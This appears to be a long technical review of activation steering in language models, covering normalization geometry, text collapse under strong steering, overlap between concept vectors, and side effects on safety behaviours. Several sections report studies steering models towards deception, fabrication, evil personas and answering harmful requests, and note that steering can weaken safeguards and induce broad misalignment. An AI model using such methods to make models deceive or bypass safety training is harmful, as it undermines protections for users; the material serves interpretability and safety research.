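Suppose the stream vector h has length 1 and the program adds a push of length α at right angles to it. The sum has length √(1 + α²), so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the original part to 1/√(1 + α²). That is 71% of its original length at α = 1, 32% at α = 3, and 10% at α = 10. If two prompts had stream vectors pointing in opposite directions, adding the same push of length 10 to both would leave the vectors only 11 degrees apart.

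Later layers can't restore what is missing. They also read normalized inputs, so the amounts they add to the stream stay limited however large α becomes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when the program steers every position, the logits approach

W × normalized v.

This expression does not depend on the prompt, so a question about tax and a request for a poem would give the same next-word probabilities.

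As α grows very large, a real transformer also behaves differently from the simplified model. In the simplified model, the logits keep growing with α, the most favored words end up with all the probability, and cross-entropy rises without end. In a real transformer, the logits settle at fixed values, so several words can keep some probability and cross-entropy levels off. A flat cross-entropy curve at high α therefore doesn't mean that the model still works well, because its output may no longer depend on the prompt.

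At a 15% push, the original part of the activation keeps 99% of its length, so one such push is far from erasing the prompt. It can still damage the text in other ways, because a small turn in a sensitive direction may change the output a lot.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models. The smallest was a one-layer network with 9 million parameters that they trained themselves, and the largest was Qwen 3 8B. The others included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, three sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of Gemma 3. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including joy, depression, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter the user).

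Of the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200, most had risen in probability and then fallen as α increased from zero, and a few had risen throughout. Choosing tokens this way favors ones that rise at some point but not ones that fall, so the falls support the theory. The tokens usually suited the concept, such as "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous" for evil, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics.

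The formula itself matched real models less closely than the overall shape did. The words with the most extreme log-odds took over when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered a middle layer. This difference is expected, because only the final layer of a real model resembles the simplified model. Steering early layers also produced rises and falls, but the words involved had less to do with the concept.

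The cross-entropy results were the cleanest. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy rose as the steering strength α moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at large α.

The S-curve appeared in most cases, but there were many exceptions. At each strength, the models wrote 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each of the 384 texts contained the concept. The judge was told to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score does not show whether the text was usable.

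Some curves dropped in the middle because punctuation, such as a dash or a period, had become the most likely next token and the text had degenerated. Early layers and some concepts gave poor curves. Lying, for example, produced less regular results than joy. The assumption that a concept is a set of tokens fits lying badly, because a lie depends on what is true and no group of words is typical of lying in the way that "laughter" is typical of joy.

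When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge model's evil score rose, dipped and rose again as the steering strength increased. At lower strengths, Gemma wrote words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt, with examples of sadness and gloom that shouldn't count, removed most of the early rise. Judges trained to follow instructions gave similar curves to one another, but a small model without that training was unreliable.

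### Separating direction from length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation h. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, argue that these two changes have different effects, which a single coefficient does not separate.

The cosine of the angle between a token's stream vector h and the steering vector v measures how closely their directions match. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. If two tokens have stream vectors of lengths 10 and 20, both at right angles to v, a push of length 10 along v affects them differently. The shorter vector turns by 45 degrees, reaching a cosine of 0.71, and becomes 41% longer. The longer one turns by 27 degrees, reaching a cosine of 0.45, and becomes 12% longer. The same coefficient therefore moves the shorter vector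 much further towards the concept.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the lengths of stream vectors in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen, except at the first few tokens of a prompt, but varied much more in Gemma.

Classifiers trained to recognize truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from only the direction of a model's activation vectors did almost as well as classifiers given the full vectors. Those given only the length did little better than guessing, so the information about these concepts lies in the direction.

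This finding supports methods that rotate h towards v without changing its length. Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation with ordinary addition, choosing a separate coefficient for every token so that both methods reached the same cosine with v. The two steered vectors then point in the same direction and differ only in length. At high cosines, rotation raised perplexity far more than addition did and lowered scores more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

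They then rotated the vectors and multiplied their length by a fixed factor. At a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the vectors by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered trait stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the length factors they tried, from 0.9 to 1.2.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a vector's length acts as a kind of capacity, so at a fixed length, a larger concept component leaves less room for the rest of the context. The geometry fits this idea. When a vector of length 1 rotates from a cosine of 0 with the concept direction to 0.7, the part that isn't the concept shrinks to 0.71. Reaching the same cosine by addition keeps that part at 1 but makes the whole vector 40% longer. Lengthening the rotated vector by 20% brings the part that isn't the concept back up to 0.86.

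Normalization complicates this explanation. The next block rescales its input, so it would compute nearly the same result from the longer vector as from the shorter one. However, a longer stream vector changes proportionally less when later layers add their fixed-size contributions, so length may keep the text from degrading by limiting how strongly those layers react to the push. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

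The benefit of extra length also depended on the method. When Aparin and Gaintseva used one coefficient for all tokens, as most researchers do, restoring each activation's original length after the addition made little difference. Turning every token's activation by the same angle, without changing its length, raised perplexity much more at high strengths. The effect therefore depends on how the turn varies across tokens as well as on its average size. All these tests steered at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through each model, so the relative importance of direction and length could differ at other layers.

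### One vector, four behaviors

Pushing further towards v doesn't always produce more of the same quality, though even an account that treats direction and length separately assumes that it does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different coefficients. Each coefficient steers the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three.

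In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task. Adding them together steers the model towards a third task unrelated to either.

The experiments contradict two principles that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, set out in 2024. One is that a longer vector means a more intense feature or more confidence that it is present. The other is that adding two features' vectors represents both features together. If neither principle is reliable, a researcher can't assume that halving a vector gives a milder version of its effect, or that results at α = 2 and α = 8 predict the result at α = 5.

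Even the simplified model allows a limited version of the first result. Suppose three words have log-odds M of 0, 1 and 2, as before, but starting probabilities in the ratio 1 to e⁻⁵ to e⁻¹⁵. The first word has 99% of the probability without steering, the second has 86% at α = 7.5, and the third has 99% at α = 15. One vector therefore produces three different outputs at three strengths, although W acts on it linearly. However, the words must take over in order of M, and no word can return once a word with a higher M has replaced it. Hewitt attributes the four-task result to strongly nonlinear processing inside the network, which has no such restriction.

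One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt found them by using gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to search for directions with this property. A vector made from the difference between two averages might correspond to something the model represents, and so might behave better.

Hewitt replies that nobody has shown vectors made by averaging activations to be more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is a strange object too, and it isn't clear what should count as a basic feature. Hewitt also cites earlier work in which vectors found by gradient descent steered better and preserved more of the output's quality. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of "natural" may exist, but thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should supply one and show that it excludes the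 counterexamples.

A vector can steer well without matching anything the model uses on its own, so performance doesn't settle whether the standard vectors capture the model's concepts. Other evidence also casts doubt on them. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations down into many simple parts. If both methods find the model's real concepts, they should agree. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the matching feature was among a vector's top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. So the vectors, the features or both fail to capture the concept as the model represents it.

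Hewitt proves that such directions exist but leaves open how common they are, and acknowledges that some directions may still behave linearly. In the sweeps by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which used ordinary difference vectors, a single concept usually became steadily more common. But the vector for evil first made Gemma 3 1B write about cold and sadness, and cruelty appeared only with a stronger push.

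## How text breaks down under strong activation steering

Adding a large enough steering vector at every position makes a transformer's output independent of the prompt. In practice, the text usually becomes incoherent well before that point.

### Forms of breakdown

The table gives invented examples of how a model steered towards caution might fail to answer "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?"

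| Failure | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Repetition | "Be careful with rice. Be careful with rice. Be careful with rice." |
| Answer cut short | "Cooked rice should always be" |
| Drift from the question | "Rice needs care, and so does your home. Test your smoke alarms every month." |
| Fluent text without content | "Food safety matters, so take suitable care whenever care is needed." |

Simple rules catch repetition and unfinished sentences but miss the other two failures. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, counted an output as degenerate if it lacked a verb or repeated short word sequences too often. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers command-line AI agents, told a judge model to look only for a sentence or phrase appearing at least three times, or a step that broke off mid-sentence with no complete sentence after it.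 The advice about smoke alarms would pass both tests.

Text can drift even when the steering vector has no subject matter. Klerings and colleagues steered only grammar, such as past or future tense, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and still saw changes of topic. These side effects depended on the steering strength, the layer, and the number of tokens steered. When the models made up a sentence, the best settings produced the wanted tense without degeneration in 94% and 96% of cases. The best settings for aspect, which distinguishes "is driving" from "has driven", succeeded in only 66% and 51% of cases.

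### How suddenly text collapses

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, studies these failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Contrastive activation addition steers with the usual difference-of-averages vectors. The paper distinguishes repetition collapse from truncation collapse, in which the output breaks off, and defines a quantitative test for each. Across seven behaviors relevant to alignment, output collapsed abruptly under some conditions. The risk depended on the behavior, the steering strength, and whether the vector was added or subtracted.

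Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar dependence in the same model. Raj steered four models towards and away from sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, using 24 prompts for each behavior. The strengths had passed a check meant to keep losses on three knowledge and reasoning tests within 3 percentage points. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B had not finished its response after 4,096 tokens on seven of the 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on five of 24 when steered towards hallucination. It always finished when steered in the opposite directions, and the other three models always did. Raj used greedy decoding, which is more prone to loops than random sampling.

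In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, text from Qwen3.5-27B broke down as the steering strength rose from 1 to 5. A judge model scored 313 responses for coherence on a scale of 0 to 100. All 313 scored above 50 at a strength of 1, but only 63 did at 3 and only four at 5. The experiment steered sixteen layers at once, so each step in strength was a large one.

Text may break down suddenly partly because the risk of failure accumulates with each token. Suppose that each token has a small chance of starting a permanent loop. If that chance is 0.01%, about 95% of 500-token answers avoid the loop. At 0.1%, 61% do, and at 1%, fewer than 1% do. When the chance is small, adding 4.6 to the logit of the token that starts the loop multiplies that chance by about a hundred, so a moderate increase in steering strength could take a model from nearly always finishing its answers to almost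 never finishing them. A one-token answer would fail at most 1% of the time at any of these rates, which is one reason multiple-choice tests can miss the problem.

The number of examples used to build a steering vector may also affect the coefficient at which text quality collapses. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) built vectors from different numbers of examples and tested coefficients from 1 to 10. With more examples, quality collapsed at higher coefficients, which the paper attributes to more stable vectors. But the difference between the two sets of activations used to build each vector also shrank as the number of examples grew. Unless the vectors were rescaled to the same length, the same coefficient would have changed the model's activations less, and this alone could explain why the collapse came at higher coefficients.

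### Four properties of a summary

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared the effects of steering four properties of summaries: topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. They steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers, at strengths from −5 to 5. The table shows average scores on news articles for the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters. A lower reading score means simpler language.

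| Property | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chosen topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Sentiment responded steadily across this range, but summaries became easier to read at a strength of 1 and then slightly harder again at 2. At 2, the standard deviation of the readability scores had also roughly doubled, from 2.8 to 5.7. In a sweep that tested higher strengths, topic focus rose up to a strength of 2 but was lower at 5 because the text itself had degraded.

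Braun and colleagues measured text quality by perplexity, repeated word pairs, and similarity to reference summaries. When they steered Llama 8B for sentiment, similarity to the references stayed level at steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell at stronger settings. When they steered it for toxicity, quality dropped substantially above 1, but toxic language appeared only from about 2, so the vector alone had no useful range. They suggest that a push strong enough to overcome the model's safety training also moves its activations outside their normal range.

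They describe two stages of breakdown. First, the model invents facts that fit the target. A summary steered towards positive sentiment might include a recovery that isn't in the article. This happened more with sentiment than with readability, which can change without changing the facts. Then, at higher strengths, the model repeats words associated with the target. A reader will notice the repetition immediately but may miss the invented facts, because the prose can still be good.

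### Inducing a trait and suppressing it

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted vectors for six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and chronically helpless) in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each persona, a judge model scored 200 responses for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers averaged the scores over five runs.

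Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell in both directions, but sooner and more steeply when they induced a trait than when they suppressed it, for all six personas in both models. They attribute the difference to how far each direction takes the model from the text it normally produces. For example, suppressing evil moves a chat model towards its usual output, while inducing evil moves it towards text it rarely writes. The scoring exaggerates the difference for the hallucination persona, because the coherence score penalizes hallucination.

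Whether text breaks down may depend more on whether steering opposes the model's training than on whether it induces or suppresses a trait. In Raj's experiment, suppressing refusal caused endless answers, but inducing it did not. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, so suppressing refusal may be the more unusual change.

Standard tests gave little warning of the collapse in coherence. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had broken down. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed. The perplexity of Qwen's text rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence fell more in one than in the other. In Llama, perplexity tracked coherence more closely.

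### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to steer. Because the stream is a running total of the outputs of earlier layers, a vector taken from it also contains information unrelated to the persona, which steering then amplifies.

Each transformer layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention part, made up of units called heads, brings in information from earlier tokens. A second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately. Izawa and colleagues computed a persona vector before and after each part and compared the vectors' directions. The direction changed sharply after the attention part of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then stayed nearly constant. Within those layers, they measured how much each head contributed to the persona vector. The same three heads, which they call style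 modulation heads, stood out for every persona.

To check that these heads matter, the researchers set their output to zero after telling Qwen to adopt a persona. The persona largely disappeared, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed about the same. Removing random heads had no such effect.

They then compared places to add the vector by the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above, which is fairer than comparing them at equal coefficients. The table shows four of the 24 comparisons. For suppression, a higher score means less of the trait remained.

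| Where the vector was added | Inducing humor, Qwen | Inducing helplessness, Llama | Inducing hallucination, Llama | Suppressing humor, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 | 40.7 |
| Stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 | 89.1 |
| Three heads only | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 100.0 |

Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were inducing evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after attention worked better. Izawa and colleagues also tried steering the heads that normally counteract a persona, to see whether they helped keep the text coherent. That lowered Qwen's humor score from 60.7 to 41.1.

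The method may be harder to apply to larger models. In Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, Izawa and colleagues found style modulation heads in several layers instead of one.

### Why random vectors do less damage

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether a random vector does as much harm as a steering vector of the same length, as it would if only length mattered. Luikham added vectors at layers 19 to 32 of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how well the steered model predicted Wikipedia text. Without steering, the model's perplexity was 4.81.

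The steering vectors represented two kinds of deception: fabrication (stating falsehoods) and omission (withholding relevant facts). Luikham built some from cases where the model had been told how to answer and others from cases where it had only an incentive to deceive. The activations came from either the prompt's last token or the response tokens.

| Vector | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
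|---|---|---|---|
| Random, six draws, added | 4.89–4.94 | 5.19–5.32 | 5.81–6.09 |
| Fabrication, instructed, from prompts, added | 5.78 | 9.12 | 15.84 |
| Fabrication, spontaneous, from responses, added | 5.52 | 9.35 | 35.50 |
| Fabrication, spontaneous, from responses, subtracted | 7.62 | 44.13 | 401 |
| Omission, spontaneous, from responses, added | 6.16 | 56.78 | 11,146 |

A random push barely affected perplexity, while the worst steering vector made the model almost useless at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity also rose more steeply with strength for the omission vector in the last row. Doubling its strength from 0.5 to 1 made the increase in log perplexity ten times as large, while the same doubling of the random push roughly quadrupled the increase, as expected for a small push.

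Geometry helps explain the gap between random vectors and steering vectors. The model's stream vector has 8,192 numbers, so a random vector typically has only about 1/√8192, or 1.1%, of its length along any particular direction that matters to later layers. For a small push of length α along direction u, the divergence from the unsteered output is about α²·s(u)/2, where s(u) measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. For a random vector, s(u) is roughly the average over all directions. A steering vector is computed from differences between the model's activations, so it is more likely to point in a direction to which the output is sensitive.

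More damage to the text did not mean stronger steering. Adding the fabrication vector from instructed prompts at a strength of 1 raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, with coherence at 97. The vector from instructed responses raised perplexity further, to 14.5, but raised the fabrication score only to 41. Steering away from an undesirable trait can also do more damage than inducing it. Subtracting the spontaneous fabrication vector, which should make the model more honest, raised perplexity far more than adding it did.

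High perplexity on Wikipedia text didn't always mean the model's answers were broken. When Luikham subtracted the fabrication vector from instructed responses at a strength of 1.5, perplexity reached 276, but the judge model gave the answers an average of 93 for coherence. The judge's scores may have been too high. In a human check, the responses that the judge scored below 90 for coherence averaged 50 from the judge and 24 from the human reader.

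Random vectors can also change behavior. Luikham steered against fabrication in cases where the unsteered model had fabricated an answer. The two prompt-based vectors made 97% and 86% of these answers honest, but random vectors also made 35% honest on average. A steering result therefore needs a comparison with random vectors as well as with the unsteered model.

Raj made a stricter comparison by scaling random vectors until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The steering vectors raised the probability of the wanted answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random vectors had almost no average effect. At Raj's selected strengths, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 6.6% on average. It rose more where the push was larger relative to the stream vector (rank correlation 0.82).

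### How errors build up

One way a steered token can affect later ones is through the text itself. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a phrase that has already appeared twice becomes more likely to appear again.

The effects of steering can also persist in the attention cache. To save computing time, the program stores vectors called keys and values for every token at every layer, and attention uses them when the model processes later tokens. If the program steers a token at layer 20, the keys and values it stores for that token in later layers include the effects of steering. They stay in the cache after steering is turned off, unless the program clears the cache and processes the conversation again.

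A rough calculation shows how this could add up. Suppose that ten layers follow the steered one, and that attention in each adds 5% of the average push on the tokens it reads. If none of the earlier tokens were steered, a new token keeps only its own push, α. By the last layer, that push grows to about 1.28α if half of them were steered, and to about 1.63α (1.05¹⁰α) if all were. The effective strength would rise over a conversation as the share of steered tokens grew, even if the operator never changed the coefficient. In a real model, attention might instead cancel part of the push.

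*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested whether steering gets worse over a conversation. One copy of Llama 3.3 70B, steered towards honesty or compassion, talked to an unsteered copy that played the user. The researchers chose steering strengths that had kept coherence within 10% of normal for a single answer. They compared a fixed push with two methods that push a token's activations only when they fall on the wrong side of a boundary.

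Under the fixed push, coherence held up over five turns of the honesty test but declined over ten turns of the compassion test. Under the two selective methods, it stayed level. The fixed push also produced the most repetition in both tests, measured by sentences and four-word sequences reused from earlier turns. Unsteered conversations also became more repetitive, but less so. A strength that is safe for one answer may therefore be too high for a long conversation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the earlier words from the effect of the cache, since both carry the push into later turns.

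Steering fewer tokens often does less damage. The workshop study of Llama 3.1 8B found that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and remained effective. *One Token Can Be Enough* reports that across four models and five tasks, steering a few tokens, or even one, often preserved more general ability than steering throughout, with a similar effect on behavior. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the cache once, before the model starts writing, and describes this as more stable than continuous steering. Steering at every token therefore seems more likely to cause harm than the mere presence of a steered entry in the cache, because each new intervention adds to the steering that earlier tokens already carry.

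### Whether larger models break sooner

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that steering may fail as models improve. The author asked Gemma 3 models of different sizes what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The author then built a vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in the same sentence and raised its strength until the models answered "owl" or became incoherent. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while still writing working code, but the largest became incoherent before they said "owl".

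This is a small test. The author measured loss of ability with five simple Python problems and ran the largest models on only one factual question. Two more questions, about geography and planets, showed the same trend among the three smaller models. The author suspects that a specific false fact is an unusually hard target and says their own lack of skill at steering may have contributed. Larger models may also store facts more redundantly, across more layers, so that one vector can't override them. A commenter who steers models by a different method reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

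*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) supports part of the argument. It steered three sizes of Llama 2 at one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in the probability of the wanted answer. The paper fits the results with

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x),

where x is the model's size in billions of parameters. The formula gives 0.21 for 7 billion parameters and 0.08 for 70 billion. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through three points, so the data don't test whether the relationship is exponential. The study also measured choices between answers, so it doesn't show whether larger models would lose coherence first.

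Braun and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their thirteen models. Steering worked better in larger models, which also stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. Changing a summary's sentiment is easier than making a model deny something it knows, which could explain the disagreement. But Luikham's 70-billion-parameter model stated falsehoods under steering even though its instructions contained the truth, and its coherence stayed at 97, so size alone doesn't prevent this. Steering a model to deceive in general may work where steering it towards a particular wrong answer does not.

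Larger models seem better at recovering while they are still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and looked for answers in which the model stopped, acknowledged a mistake and returned to the question. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller Llama and Gemma models did it less often. These recoveries are too rare to explain a general failure of steering in large models. The researchers made them more common with prompts and with fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, so resistance depends on training as well as size.

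## Changes in behaviour that the steering was not aimed at

Steering can change behaviour it was not aimed at, even when the model's answers remain fluent and relevant. This happens partly because steering vectors for different concepts overlap, and partly because later layers mix concepts that were separate at the layer where the vector was added.

### How one push moves several concepts

Suppose that u and v are directions of length 1 for two different concepts. Adding αv to the stream vector changes its component along u by

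α × (the cosine between u and v).

If the directions for politeness and agreement have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a push of 10 units towards politeness also moves the activations 7 units towards agreement. Doubling the push doubles both movements, so changing the strength can't separate the two concepts. If the cosine were negative, the push towards politeness would reduce agreement.

The way researchers make steering vectors can cause them to overlap far more than random directions, which hardly overlap in a space this large. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* built vectors for four values that might shape an answer about climate: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. Each vector was the model's average activations under a persona that held the value, minus its average activations under a neutral prompt. In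 Llama 3.2 3B, the cosines between the four vectors ranged from 0.54 to 0.87.

More than 70% of the variation in these vectors lay along one shared direction, which the paper interprets as a general tendency to be opinionated. Every persona had opinions and the neutral prompt had none, so the subtraction left this tendency in all four vectors.

Later layers can also link directions that don't overlap. A unit that responds to the sum of two concepts reacts to a push along either one, even if their directions are at right angles. Many units have thresholds, so an off-target effect can appear suddenly as the strength rises. If a unit responds only when its input exceeds 12, for example, a push of 10 has no effect through that unit, but a push of 15 does. Other layers may cancel part of the overlap. The cosine is therefore useful for identifying which concepts are at risk, but not for predicting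 how much the text will change.

### Correcting for overlap

An operator can cancel the unwanted movement by subtracting some of the second vector. With a cosine of c, moving 10 units along v and none along u requires these coefficients:

for v: 10 / (1 − c²)
for u: −10c / (1 − c²).

At c = 0.7, the coefficients are 19.6 and −13.7. Both are larger in magnitude than the original 10 because subtracting u also removes part of the wanted movement along v, which the operator then has to replace. At c = 0.87, the coefficients grow to 41 and −36. The two pushes partly cancel, but the combined vector is still longer than the original push, with a length of 14 in the first case and 20 in the second.

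The multi-value study extends this calculation to any number of values. It puts all the cosines into a matrix G and sets the coefficients to G⁻¹w, where w lists the movement wanted along each direction. The correction is exact at the layer where the program adds the vector, but it may not remain exact in later layers.

To measure spillover in the text, the researchers generated a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 200 climate questions. A judge model chose which answer put more emphasis on a given value, with a tie counting as half a win. A win rate of 50% therefore means no overall change. The target effect is the steered answer's win rate on the value it was steered towards, and spillover is its average win rate on the other three values. The net steering effect is the target effect minus spillover.

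The correction raised the target effect from 55.2% to 56.8% and lowered spillover from 49.4% to 42.9%, so the net effect rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points. The net effect increases as much when the other values are suppressed as when the target is strengthened, and most of the gain came from answers that gave the other values less emphasis than the unsteered model did. That suits a user who wants one value to stand out, but spillover was already near 50%, and a correction that only removed leakage would have left it there.

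A sweep on 20 questions shows how the correction behaves at different strengths.

| α | Uncorrected: target | Uncorrected: spillover | Corrected: target | Corrected: spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| 26 | 68.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| 35 | 71.9% | 64.8% | 80.0% | 55.2% |
| 45 | 74.4% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 47.3% |

On these questions, steering without the correction raised the other values too, and the correction removed this spillover only at the higher strengths. Without the correction, spillover stayed level as strength increased, while the target effect rose by 12 points. This conflicts with the paper's claim that more strength amplifies both in proportion, although 20 questions are too few to be conclusive.

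The correction slightly reduced text quality. On the first 50 questions, average perplexity was 2.27 without steering, 2.48 with ordinary steering and 2.60 with the correction. GPT-4o rated fluency at 4.16, 3.98 and 4.00 out of 5 respectively, so the loss of fluency came from steering itself, not from the larger coefficients.

People who compared 240 pairs of answers also favored the correction. They judged the steered answer stronger on the target value 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. On the other values, the rates were 14% and 12%. The improvement people saw was therefore in stronger emphasis on the target, whereas the judge model's ratings had shown mainly weaker emphasis on other values. People's rates don't distinguish ties from preferences for the unsteered answer, so they could hide some suppression.

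The correction is less useful when someone wants to raise two overlapping values together, because it is meant to separate them. For a pair with a cosine of 0.62, it improved the net effect from −0.5 to 5.5 points. For a pair with a cosine of 0.87, it reduced the effect from 15.5 to 3.5. The gains were also smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, between 2.4 and 4.4 points.

A plain instruction to emphasize one value had a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the effect of corrected steering. Combining the instruction with corrected steering at half strength raised the effect to 27.7 points on the first 100 questions, with about the same perplexity and fluency as corrected steering alone.

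### Side effects on other safety behaviors

The climate experiment measured four related values. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects across 17 datasets in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models towards answering harmful requests and away from two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. They also measured reasoning, factual misconceptions, moral judgment, political views and several social behaviors, such as sycophancy, favoring a brand and needlessly prolonging a conversation.

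Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is

√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²),

taken over every dataset outside the group being steered. If three scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 20 points, entanglement is 10. An improvement counts as much as a decline, so the number measures disturbance and doesn't show whether the model became worse.

Social behaviors and normative judgment (morality and politics) changed most, whichever behavior the researchers steered. The highest entanglement for a group of behaviors exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. The largest single decline was 76%, in a social behavior. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% throughout, so an operator who checked only reasoning tests would have missed most of these changes.

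The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering towards harmful requests made Llama much more biased and worse at moral judgment, but hardly affected Qwen on either. One method of steering towards harmful requests even made both models less likely to subtly change a writer's position when rewording it.

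Siu and colleagues also divided the improvement in the target behavior by entanglement. The table gives this ratio for the two protective goals. CAA, PCA and LAT add a vector to the activation, while DIM and ACE have no strength to set because they remove the part of the activation that lies along a vector.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
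| CAA | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |

For hallucination, 13 of the 15 ratios are below 1, so the typical side effect was larger than the improvement. A negative ratio means that the target behavior itself got worse, because entanglement can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead read it to mean that side effects outweighed the improvement. Most of the ratios for bias are above 1, but some of these reflect small improvements with even smaller side effects, as with LAT, which had little effect on bias overall.

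Two steering methods with the same aim can have opposite side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, PCA also made it contradict a supplied text less often, while CAA made it do so more often. We would expect this from overlap if the two methods found different vectors for the same behavior.

These results came from fairly restrained steering. The researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 in KL divergence. When they dropped this check, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt seemed relevant reduced the side effects, though not in every case.

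### Broad misbehavior, and how broken text can hide it

Steering for a harmless trait can weaken a model's safeguards against misuse, as *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) report. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering associated with one narrow fault made models behave badly in many unrelated areas.

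The researchers gave six models two sets of harmful requests. Without steering, at most 4.3% of the answers to either set were both harmful and coherent. With steering, the share ranged from 11% to 62%, depending on the model and the set.

Steering with a comparison vector associated with a harmless version of the same task produced no harmful answers to 613 requests, and all but one of the answers were coherent. The researchers used the same coefficient for both vectors but didn't rescale them to the same length, so a difference in length could explain part of the contrast.

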